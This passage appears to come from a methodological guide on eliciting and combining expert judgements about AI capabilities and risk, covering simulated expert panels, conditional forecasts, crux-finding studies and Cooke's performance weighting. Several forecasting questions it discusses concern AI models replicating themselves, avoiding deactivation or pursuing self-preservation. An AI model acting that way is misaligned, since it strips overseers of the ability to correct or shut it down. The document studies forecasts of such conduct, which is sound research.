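When the OECD repeated the exercise in 2021, it used an online survey followed by a three-hour meeting. Experts interpreted the old instructions differently. Some pictured a system built to answer these particular questions, while others pictured one with the general ability the questions were meant to sample. Some also thought the $1 million development budget was unrealistic. In later studies, the OECD described what each test measured and gave sample questions. For the school science test, it asked experts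 to imagine one system that would answer every question. For occupational tasks, it allowed any amount of development work that used established techniques. Its advisers also favoured asking experts how confident they were that the system would succeed, instead of asking them to answer yes, no or maybe.

Agreement on the literacy questions rose between 2016 and the later studies, but agreement on numeracy did not, and the ratings still varied a good deal. Yet when the experts met in 2021 to discuss numeracy, they largely agreed about what AI could do. Baret and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the instructions and partly to which benchmarks each expert knew. A specialist in language, for instance, might not have heard about recent progress in computer vision.

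The OECD invited the experts to revise their ratings after the meeting, but none of them went back to the long survey, so the numbers still showed disagreements that the conversation had resolved. The organisers of the malware workshop instead collected the second answers before moving on to the next exercise. Anyone who wants usable second-round numbers should probably do the same and keep the list of questions short.

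Expert panels also proved more expensive than the OECD had expected, and the experts kept citing benchmark results to justify their ratings, so the OECD decided to use those results directly. *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes the nine scales the OECD built instead, which cover abilities such as language and social interaction and have five levels each. Thirty specialists helped to develop the scales and 25 researchers reviewed them. The OECD published them in June 2025, with ratings that described AI as of November 2024. The ratings are based first on test results, while experts judge how relevant the tests are and fill the gaps where no good test exists. The OECD also planned to start a monthly expert survey in 2026 on abilities that public benchmarks do not cover.

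It makes sense for a developer to divide the work the same way. If a reliable test already answers the question, a panel will mostly repeat the result and cost more. Experts are more useful where people disagree about what a result means, as the two groups did in the malware workshop.

### Language models as panellists

Consulting experts is slow and expensive, so Lorenz and Fritz replaced the whole panel with language models. In their cybersecurity experiments, one model played five personas, including a malware analyst, a former intelligence officer and a security compliance specialist. Each persona read the evidence and gave an estimate, a plausible range and reasons. A language model acting as facilitator summarised the answers anonymously, and the personas then revised their own. Repeating the malware study this way with GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69.

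To check the estimates against known answers, Lorenz and Fritz used Cybench and two other security benchmarks, BountyBench and CyberGym. They hid one result at a time, showed the panel the rest, and asked for the missing success rate. For panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predicted and measured rates was between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 would mean that they rose together in a perfectly straight line. The predictions were off by about five percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other results.

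These results are good, but the task was narrower than the organiser's. The personas gave only one round of answers, so the test doesn't show whether the later rounds help. On BountyBench, the correlation was high partly because every AI agent was much better at repairing flaws than at detecting them. Within a single type of task, the correlation was 0.71. On CyberGym, the largest error occurred when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, as new frontier models often are.

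The personas' ranges were much less reliable. They contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as calibrated.

The malware question had no known answer, so the simulated panels were compared with the human ones. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by an average of 5 points, while the two human groups differed by 16.6. In a ransomware study by SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk, simulated panels also came close to the medians of the nine human experts on most of the probabilities.

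The models did worse on open-ended counts and distant forecasts. For the number of criminal groups that would be active if they had a very capable model, the human median was 30, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Opus 4.1's was 175. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050, under strong warming, both models' medians were about half the human median. For 2300, the models differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

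A simulated panel can also look united when the answer is very uncertain. In the ransomware study, personas that ran on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after seeing the facilitator's summary. The same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. So the choice of model mattered more than the choice of persona, and most of the apparent agreement came from asking one model five times and then showing it its own average.

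In one case this process removed the right answer. A worksheet stated that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that the average payment is $550,000. The question was meant to ask how much a victim pays when they do pay, but its wording was ambiguous. Four of the five Opus personas multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000. The fifth understood the question as intended and answered $575,000. After the summary showed that this answer was an outlier, the persona lowered it to $275,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every persona's estimate for the least capable model was within 6% of $550,000.

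This suggests using simulated panels to try out a question before scarce human experts see it. If the personas' reasons show that they read the question in two different ways, the organiser can fix the wording for a few dollars. A simulated panel can also give a provisional estimate when a new test result arrives and there is no time to call the experts back, as long as the question is specific and the evidence is in the briefing. Lorenz and Fritz recommend gauging uncertainty from the first-round answers and the differences between models, instead of from the final spread.

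On question 2 of the running example, all five experts gave 0.10. Their agreement would carry some weight if they were five people who had answered separately. If they were five personas of one model, the organiser should treat their answers as little more than a single opinion and ask human experts before concluding that nobody disagrees.

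## Finding what the disagreement turns on

Suppose question 1 of the running example is about the insider at the water company. The experts accept the wording, have heard each other's reasons and have revised their answers in private. One of them, Ada, still puts the probability at 0.40, and another, Ben, at 0.04. Even a well-designed test might not change either estimate, so the organiser should find out which results would change their minds before paying for one.

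In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree look for that evidence together. Each side first has to describe the other's position fairly. Then, before seeing any results, they agree on what would count as evidence and which way it should shift their views. If they wait until afterwards, the side that the result goes against can always say the test was flawed.

When Ada and Ben try this, they find they agree on more than their answers suggest. Both think a model that can get through a replica of the network by itself might well help an insider, and that a model that can't would be almost no help. But Ada is nearly sure the model can do it, and Ben is nearly sure it can't.

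### Asking for conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. Let U be the claim in dispute and C a positive result on a test that might settle it. The organiser asks each expert for four numbers:

- P(U), the probability of the claim as things stand
- P(C), the probability that the test is positive
- P(U if C), the probability of the claim if the test is positive
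- P(U if not C), the probability of the claim if the test is negative

The numbers have to fit together:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + P(not C) × P(U if not C)

For the test on the replica network, Ada answers 0.40, 0.95, 0.42 and 0.02. These are coherent, because 0.95 × 0.42 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.40. If she gave 0.60 for P(U if C) instead, the sum would be 0.57, and the organiser should ask her which number she wants to change.

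Any three of the numbers determine the fourth, so some organisers save time by asking for only three. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues did this in a project for the Forecasting Research Institute, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and calculated P(U if not C) themselves. Three answers can still be inconsistent. For example, if an expert gives 0.05 for P(U), 0.20 for P(C) and 0.40 for P(U if C), the last two imply a P(U) of at least 0.08. The team dropped 13 answers, about 2% of the total, for incoherence.

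The same arithmetic can correct a forecast. One participant in the project had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a hundred million, but also said there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change that figure, almost certainly upwards. Someone who expects to raise a forecast should raise it now, and when the participant noticed this, they multiplied the figure by ten.

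Experts also need to know that, when the organiser is choosing tests, an "if" question asks what they would believe after seeing the result, including anything else the result suggests about the model. This can differ from the effect they think an event would have. For example, someone might believe that a new AI law would reduce risk and still become more worried on hearing that it had passed, because governments would probably pass it only if AI had become alarming.

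### Scoring a question

The Forecasting Research Institute uses two scores to compare candidate questions. Value of information (VOI) measures how much an answer is expected to change one forecaster's estimate. Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much it is expected to narrow the gap between two forecasters' estimates.

Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

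KL(*a*, *b*) = *a* × log(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) × log((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*))

This is the penalty, on average, for continuing to forecast *b* when the right probability is *a*, if forecasters are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The figures here use logarithms to base 10. VOI is the average divergence between the forecaster's new and old probabilities:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U if not C), P(U))

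For Ada and the network test, this is 0.95 × KL(0.42, 0.40) + 0.05 × KL(0.02, 0.40), or about 0.009. She expects to learn little, because she thinks she already knows the result.

For VOD, the disagreement between two people with probabilities *a* and *b* is KL(*a*, *b*) + KL(*b*, *a*). VOD is their disagreement now minus their average disagreement once they know the answer. Averaging requires a single P(C), so the institute takes the geometric mean of the two people's odds. Ada's 0.95 is odds of 19 to 1 for a positive result and Ben's 0.05 is 19 to 1 against, so the compromise is even odds, or 0.50. The institute calls a question a convergent crux if its VOD is positive, meaning the pair should disagree less after the answer, and a divergent crux if its VOD is negative, meaning they should disagree more.

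Suppose the organiser could instead pay security specialists to read the model's advice and judge whether a novice could use it. Ada would take their verdict very seriously. Ben would ignore it because he thinks people can't tell whether advice would work just by reading it.

| | Network test | Specialists' review |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a positive result (Ada, Ben) | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.50 |
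| Ada's forecast after a positive or negative result | 0.42 or 0.02 | 0.70 or 0.10 |
| Ben's forecast after a positive or negative result | 0.42 or 0.02 | 0.04 or 0.04 |
| VOI for Ada | 0.009 | 0.089 |
| VOI for Ben | 0.018 | 0 |
| VOD | 0.433 | −0.156 |

The review is more than nine times as good as the network test by Ada's VOI, but worse than doing nothing by VOD. A negative review would bring Ada and Ben within 6 percentage points of each other, but a positive one would leave them 66 points apart, and VOD gives more weight to the larger gap. The network test would remove the whole disagreement, because its result will surprise one of them and they agree about what that result would mean.

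The VOI score suits a single adviser who wants to learn, and the VOD score suits two advisers whose dispute is holding up a decision. Neither score takes account of the decision itself. For example, the review could change Ada's estimate a lot, but never bring it below the action threshold of 0.10. A later section therefore measures tests by the decision-maker's losses.

VOI also depends on how uncertain the forecaster was initially. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 0.001 can't expect to learn much even from being told whether it is true. To compare forecasters, the institute therefore divides each VOI by that forecaster's maximum possible VOI, which is the VOI of learning whether U is true. For Ada, the network test's VOI is 3% of the maximum and the review's is 30%.

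### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Rosenberg and colleagues tried all this in April and May 2023, on a much larger question than the one about the water company. They asked whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. Of the 22 participants, 11 were worried, mostly researchers who work on AI safety or know the subject well. The other 11 were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records in forecasting competitions.

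The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the best into questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four.

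The two sides hardly converged. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The arguments probably caused only part of this small shift, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each side could summarise the other's best arguments well.

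One of the strongest cruxes was whether capability evaluations by METR or a similar group would find that AI models could replicate themselves and avoid being deactivated, a question discussed earlier for its ambiguous wording. The researchers compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, and a version of this question was the strongest convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs. No other question was the strongest for more than seven pairs.

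Even this question would settle very little. In the pair with the median score, a sceptic known as Blake gave catastrophe a 0.2% chance and a concerned participant known as Yael gave it 22.9%. Yael would move to 30.5% if the evaluators found the capabilities and to 19.4% if they didn't, while Blake would stay close to 0.2% either way. A positive finding would therefore widen the gap, and the question counts as convergent only because both think a negative finding is more likely. On average, it would close the gap of nearly 23 percentage points by roughly one point, or about 5%.

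The question due by 2030 with the highest VOI for the concerned group had the lowest VOD of all. It asked whether at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, would say their estimates of the risk had halved. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change theirs. For the median pair, learning the answer would increase the disagreement by about 10%. The sceptics would learn most from hearing that superforecasters had become more worried. An organiser who wants a result that both sides will accept should avoid tests that depend on the judgement of people only one side trusts.

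The exercise also helped identify questions not worth investigating. Six had a VOI of zero for the median participant in both groups, meaning that the answer would not change that participant's mind. They included whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether the United States would require testing before AI systems are deployed. Finding this out took only ten minutes per person. But a zero was sometimes due to the question's wording. A question about published examples of AI models pursuing subgoals such as self-preservation scored zero, partly because participants thought such examples would be easy to produce. Other questions about the same worry scored well.

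Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much each side expected the other to learn. For the sceptics, they combined the sceptics' own predictions of how they would react to each answer with the concerned group's probabilities for those answers. The evaluation question rose from eighth place to second, and its median VOI rose more than a hundredfold. Like Ada and Ben, the two groups had very different expectations of what the evaluators would find. A gap like this suggests a test that experts would pass over if the organiser asked them only what they themselves expected to learn.

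Much of the dispute was about timing. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a halving of the population or widespread misery, the median probability was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also differed over how far to trust long theoretical arguments without real examples to support them. No test that produces results by 2030 could settle most of these differences.

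### Finding cruxes by interview

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for cruxes by separately interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewer asked each person for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by a certain year and that, if they happened, would greatly raise the person's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The two of them arranged these events in a conditional tree, a diagram that shows how the estimate changes depending on whether each event happens. Other members of the team then worked out the precise wording, which experts tend to find tedious, and produced 75 questions.

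Eight forecasters, all but one of them official superforecasters, spent about a minute answering each of the 75 questions, then around 20 minutes on each one that passed this first filter. They had to redo any incoherent answers. For comparison, they also rated ten of the most popular questions about AI on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative, measured as a share of the maximum value of information. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.025). For questions due later, the ratio was 11, but with so few forecasters that could have been chance.

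The comparison somewhat favours the interviews. People on forecasting sites choose questions that interest them, without considering what the answers would reveal about extinction. The same eight forecasters had also helped choose which interview questions went into the final survey. Single answers also had a large effect on the averages. The best question due by 2030 asked whether AI systems would be shutting large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections or homes. It averaged 3.55% of the maximum, but one forecaster's score was 25%. That person gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised their estimate of the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened.

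Organisers have good reason to ask experts directly which questions matter to them, rather than rely on other people's guesses. McCaslin et al. asked five colleagues who knew the concerned experts well to guess which questions those experts would find most informative. For questions due by 2030, the ones the colleagues ranked highly tended to score badly with the experts, and one that the team had drawn at random from the bottom half of the colleagues' ranking came second in the experts' ratings. Only four or five experts rated each question, so the exact order means little.

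The full procedure takes a lot of time. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews in most cases, and writing up only one or two questions from each. An organiser with five experts and one disputed capability could probably do that in a week.

### Imagining the results of research tests

A 2025 pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute comes closer to a choice between capability tests. Eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten superforecasters considered whether AI progress would accelerate threefold once AI could do AI research. They estimated the probability that "effective compute" would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms, which are measured by how much more computing power a developer would have needed to get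 the same gains from the old algorithms.

The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked both groups to suppose that AI had achieved certain results:

- If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month, the medians would be 20.5% and 18%. The gap would shrink from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters would move.
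- If AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, neither group would learn much. Many of them already expected this by 2027.
- If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts would think a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters would remain much more doubtful.

A month-long comparison with human researchers would presumably cost far more than another run of RE-Bench. Judging by these answers, it might still be a better use of the money, because people didn't already think they knew what the result would be.

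But even a good result on acceleration wouldn't settle a larger dispute. METR also asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' medians were above 18% for each, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. When both groups supposed that progress had accelerated threefold, or even tenfold, their forecasts rose but stayed far apart. The experts generally assumed that such progress would mean artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. The superforecasters were split on this, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst. A better test of research ability wouldn't measure physical limits such as how quickly people can build power stations.

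### Whether people know what would change their minds

All these studies were very small. Rosenberg and colleagues tested how much their rankings depended on who took part by repeatedly drawing random groups of 11 from the original participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once in a group. The concerned group's top few questions kept their places, but the order of most of the sceptics' questions was largely noise. METR likewise warns that some of its medians are fragile, because participants' answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude.

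This matters a great deal if the panel is supposed to represent expert opinion in general, but less if the organiser only needs to know what would settle an argument between particular people. For example, if Ada and Ben are the two advisers who have to agree before the release, the panel doesn't need to include anyone else.

A more serious problem is that people may be wrong about how they would react. Most of the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration didn't expect particular policies to affect their forecasts much, yet a few made large changes during the project because policymakers had started paying attention. Another question was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second deadlier or more costly than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that two such disasters would raise the probability of catastrophe to 37%, compared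 with the group's starting point of 25%. After an hour, the median answer was 17%. Perhaps the extra time led people to think about how governments would respond. An organiser using the ten-minute answers would have got the direction of the change wrong.

So it is worth giving experts an hour on any question that might lead to an expensive test, even if ten minutes is enough to discard the rest. Unlike people who study the year 2100, organisers of capability tests may also get a result within weeks. They can then ask Ada for her new probability, compare it with the one she predicted, and learn how far to rely on her conditional forecasts next time. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a similar check on their own forecasters as the answers to the 2030 questions become known.

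The formulas work for any claim, so they can be applied to questions that bear more directly on whether to release a model next month than the chance of extinction by 2100 does. Some of the low scores probably reflect the long forecast period, since evidence from seven years can only partly inform a forecast for the following seventy. A question about what an existing model can do should have better cruxes, as METR's month-long projects suggest. But none of the three studies shows that choosing tests by VOI or VOD leads to better release decisions.

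### Asking a language model for its cruxes

If people find it hard to name their cruxes, they could ask a language model instead, and a simulated panel costs only a few dollars. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested whether models can predict what their own forecasts will depend on. They had models forecast 59 college basketball games, nine times each, and 15 events from Metaculus, about 30 times each. They then compared the forecasts in pairs and extracted the factual questions on which the two disagreed and whose answers could have changed the conclusion.

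The cruxes that models predicted in advance had little to do with what the forecasts actually disagreed about. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, a model listed free throws as a possible deciding factor, but one point of disagreement between the forecasts was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. For the Metaculus events, the model predicting the cruxes had only the text of the question, while the forecasts drew on web searches. In the basketball experiment, however, the model had every report that the forecasts used, and its predictions were still poor.

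The researchers measured the overlap by pooling the predicted and actual cruxes, grouping those that meant the same thing, and counting the groups that contained both kinds. The overlap was smaller than when they shuffled the labels at random. Shuffling shows how much overlap to expect if both lists came from the same source, so the result means that the lists were different. A model could produce less overlap than shuffling does without doing worse than blind guessing.

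Extracting cruxes from a single finished forecast worked better but still missed many. In the basketball games, nine forecasts produced a median of 28 distinct cruxes, and five of the nine forecasts contained about 61% of these on average. CruxBench, another benchmark that Reber and colleagues describe, scores a model by how far the answer to its chosen crux moves a prediction market. The strongest model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a baseline that picks the time of the answer at random.

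An organiser who wants a language model's help should therefore have it produce many complete forecasts and compare them, instead of asking it for a list of cruxes. The comparison will still show only where the model's forecasts differ. If every forecast assumes that the water company's security software works, that assumption will never appear as a crux, even if it is the only thing Ada and Ben disagree about.

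## Combining and weighting the experts

After the final round, the organiser has five private answers to question 1 of the running example: 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.40. Ben gave 0.04 and Ada gave 0.40. The developer needs a single probability to compare with the action threshold of 0.10, although some decisions can be made without one, as a later section explains. There are several reasonable ways to combine the five answers, and they lead to different decisions on this question.

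### Three ways to pool probabilities

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of experts. The median is the middle answer. For the geometric mean of odds, the organiser converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root, and converts the result back into a probability.

| Rule | Calculation for question 1 | Result | Safeguards |
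|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.66 / 5 | 0.132 | Strict |
| Median | Third of five answers | 0.05 | Ordinary |
| Geometric mean of odds | (0.0204 × 0.0417 × 0.0526 × 0.1765 × 0.6667)^(1/5) = 0.088; then 0.088 / 1.088 | 0.081 | Ordinary |

The mean suits a decision-maker who thinks any of the experts could be right but can't tell which. If each has a one-in-five chance of being right, the overall probability is the mean. This gives a single high estimate a lot of influence. Ada's answer contributes 0.08 of the 0.132 mean, and an answer of 0.50 from her would have brought the mean to the threshold even if the other four had said zero.

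The median protects the result from a single extreme answer, such as the 60 that a participant in the reef study wrote instead of 0.6. But Ada could raise her probability from 0.40 to 0.99 and the median would stay at 0.05. This is a serious weakness when the harm is large and the threshold is low, because one expert with a good reason to worry may be enough to justify the precaution.

Supporters of geometric averaging value it for being "externally Bayesian", a property that Colson and Cooke (2017) mention in their review of pooling rules in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. It means that when new evidence arrives, the organiser can pool the experts' answers before or after updating them and get the same figure. In the running example, a positive test result is eight times as likely if the model has the capability (0.8 against 0.1), so it multiplies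 every expert's odds by eight. The geometric mean of odds then becomes 0.41 in either order. The arithmetic mean becomes 0.55 if the organiser pools first and 0.42 if the experts update first. To make the two arithmetic figures agree, the organiser would also have to give more weight, after the test, to the experts who had thought a positive result more likely.

The geometric mean is very sensitive to answers near zero. If the first expert said 0.0001 instead of 0.02, the geometric mean would fall from 0.081 to 0.029, while the arithmetic mean would fall only from 0.132 to 0.128. A single answer of exactly zero would make the pooled probability zero.

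Ranges need more care than single probabilities. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) give the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the lower ends and the upper ends gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. The paper recommends instead averaging the probabilities that the experts give to each possible value. In another of its examples, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their averaged distributions was close to the correct answer of 200.

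### Cooke's classical model

So far, every expert has counted equally. The best-known alternative is Roger Cooke's classical model, which weights experts by their accuracy on seed questions. These are questions from the experts' field whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know, but the experts don't. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) sets out the calculation.

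For each seed question, an expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The organiser counts how often each interval did contain it. Here are two invented experts who answered ten seed questions:

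| Where the truth fell | Expected in 10 | Careful expert | Overconfident expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Calibration score | | 0.83 | 0.002 |

To get the calibration score, the organiser first measures how far the observed shares *s* are from the expected shares *p*. With *N* seed questions, the measure is:

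2*N* × the sum over the four intervals of *s* × ln(*s*/*p*)

This comes to 0.9 for the careful expert and 15.0 for the overconfident one. The calibration score is the chance that an expert whose probabilities were right would do at least this badly through bad luck. The organiser reads it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 means the answers fit the expert's stated probabilities well, and a score near 0 means they almost certainly don't.

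An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. This measures how concentrated the expert's answers are compared with an even spread of probability over a range that covers everyone's answers and the truth, plus a margin. On a range from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one who gives 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23.

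An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The organiser then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and uses them to take a weighted mean. Calibration affects the weights much more than information does. Even if the overconfident expert had the narrow ranges and the careful expert the wide ones, the careful expert would get about 90 times the overconfident expert's weight.

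The cut-off is there to encourage honesty, since with it experts get the best score in the long run only by stating what they believe. The organiser tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the pooled answer the best score on the seed questions. This often leaves some experts with no weight, including some with good scores. Cooke says this doesn't mean rejecting them, because a smaller group already captures what they contributed.

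Question 1 asks for the probability that a yes-or-no claim is true, so the weighting method needs a small change. The organiser can either take the weights from seed questions about quantities or use yes-or-no seed questions and check, for example, whether events that an expert gave a 20% chance happened about 20% of the time.

Suppose the seed questions produce weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, in the order in which the five answers are listed. The weighted mean is:

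0.4 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.08

The equally weighted mean was 0.132, so the weights have changed the decision from strict to ordinary safeguards, largely by cutting Ada's share from 0.2 to 0.1. A slight error in her weight could change it back, because she would need only 10.4% of the total to bring the panel up to the threshold if the other four shared the rest equally. A cut-off that removed the last three experts, including Ada, would discard her warning and give a result of 0.029.

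### The argument over equal weights

In the first large comparison, performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of the 45 studies that had used Cooke's model. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), a paper on tracing materials through the economy, makes two objections to this result. The comparison scored both methods with the formula that had set the performance weights, and on the same seed questions. The weights might do much worse on other questions.

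Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how the method performs on questions that were not used to set the weights. Cooke (2008) agreed that this was the most important issue Clemen had raised. The question is hard to settle directly, because people consult experts about things that are hard to measure, and the true answers rarely become known. Researchers therefore set the weights with some of the seed questions, whose answers they know, and test them on the rest. Clemen did this for 14 studies, leaving out one seed question at a time. Performance weights did better than equal weights in nine of them, which could easily be chance.

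Colson and Cooke object that hiding one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin a 0.8 chance of landing heads, another gives it 0.2, and it has landed heads and tails equally often. The experts have done equally well, so they get equal weights and the pooled probability of tails is 0.5. But if the researcher hides one of the tails, the first expert appears to have done better and gets four times the weight of the second. The pooled probability of the hidden tail falls to 0.32. Hiding a head instead favours the second expert, so in both cases the expert who was wrong about the hidden toss gains weight.

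Colson and Cooke instead set the weights with 80% of the seed questions in each study and tested them on the other 20%, trying every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, a result with a probability of 0.001 if the two methods were equally good. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42. Their advantage came from giving narrower ranges. On calibration alone, they did slightly worse than equal weights, averaging 0.43 against 0.54.

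These tests still use Cooke's own scores, so they don't address the objection to the formula. An earlier analysis that Colson and Cooke describe partly addresses it. It measured only which median was closer to the truth on the hidden questions, and the performance-weighted median was closer 74% of the time.

Other critics doubt that a handful of questions can reveal stable differences between experts. If the differences are mostly luck, the weights are noise. In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, Cooke (2015) complained that one such critique did not use the extensive public data on how experts perform. Cooke and colleagues later tested whether luck explained the differences by shuffling answers among each panel's members 1,000 times. If only luck separated the experts, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 panels, the average calibration score was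 higher than in 95% of the shuffles. Luck alone would produce two or three such panels. The researchers estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

They also found that about three-quarters of the experts were so badly calibrated that a standard statistical test would reject their probabilities. This helps explain why weighting can work, since identifying the remaining quarter or so can improve the combined judgement a lot. Weighting had the largest advantage in studies where a single expert was good enough to receive all the weight. The same seems to be true of panels of language models. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), equal weights are competitive when every model is strong, and Cooke's weights help more clearly when some are unreliable.

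The evidence is much thinner for yes-or-no questions like question 1. Hanea, McBride and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, applied Cooke's weights to one group of about ten people in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. The group already consisted of the previous year's best forecasters. The weights improved its accuracy slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant and was measured on the same questions used to set the weights.

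Performance weighting looks worthwhile when experts give ranges and the organiser can find ten or more good seed questions. When experts instead give probabilities for yes-or-no claims, equal weights are a reasonable default, and performance weights are better used as a check.

### Seed questions for AI

A developer has an unusual source of seed questions in its own unpublished test results. For question 1, it could ask what share of the steps towards the control server an earlier model completed in the replica network, or how long novices using that model took to get past the first machine. These questions are close to the one in dispute, and the organiser can score the answers the same day. The experts must not have seen the results or be able to work them out from published ones, which is another reason to leave the developer's own engineers off the panel.

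Finding such questions takes time and, according to Cooke and colleagues, deep knowledge of the subject. They report that in a recent study of ice sheets, the team spent longer agreeing on the best set of questions than producing the candidates. An organiser with only eight days would need to have the questions ready before the panel meets.

The organiser can also ask for forecasts that can be checked within months. The Forecasting Research Institute does this in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. One question was about METR's time horizon, the length of software task that the best AI model completes 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. The outcomes are usually known too late to help with the current model, but they build up a record of the experts' accuracy for the next panel.

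The answers to seed questions about AI are also likely to share a common cause. If a new training method makes models better at everything, an expert who did not foresee it will underestimate ten benchmarks at once, and the calibration score will count one mistake as ten. Calleo (2026) simulated the general problem in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. When seed questions were related, Cooke's score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies from the social sciences, 18 to 21 seed questions contained only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

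Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't solve this. Calleo calculates that if every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, the whole set is worth at most about 15 independent questions, however many it contains. Ten benchmarks for one model may be worth far fewer than ten independent questions, so it is better to mix models, tasks and kinds of user, and to include some results that were worse than people expected.

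According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI forecaster won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, in September 2026, and others came second and fifth. Language models are also easier to score than people, because developers can give a model only the information that was available on some past date and have it forecast events whose outcomes are now known. As long as the model didn't learn those outcomes in training, this could give a simulated panellist a record of hundreds of questions in a day.

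### How forecasters have scored on AI progress

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered forecasts from 169 specialists and superforecasters in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of its 172 questions to come due. The questions on AI included four about benchmarks: the results models would achieve on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY), and when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what then happened:

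| | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

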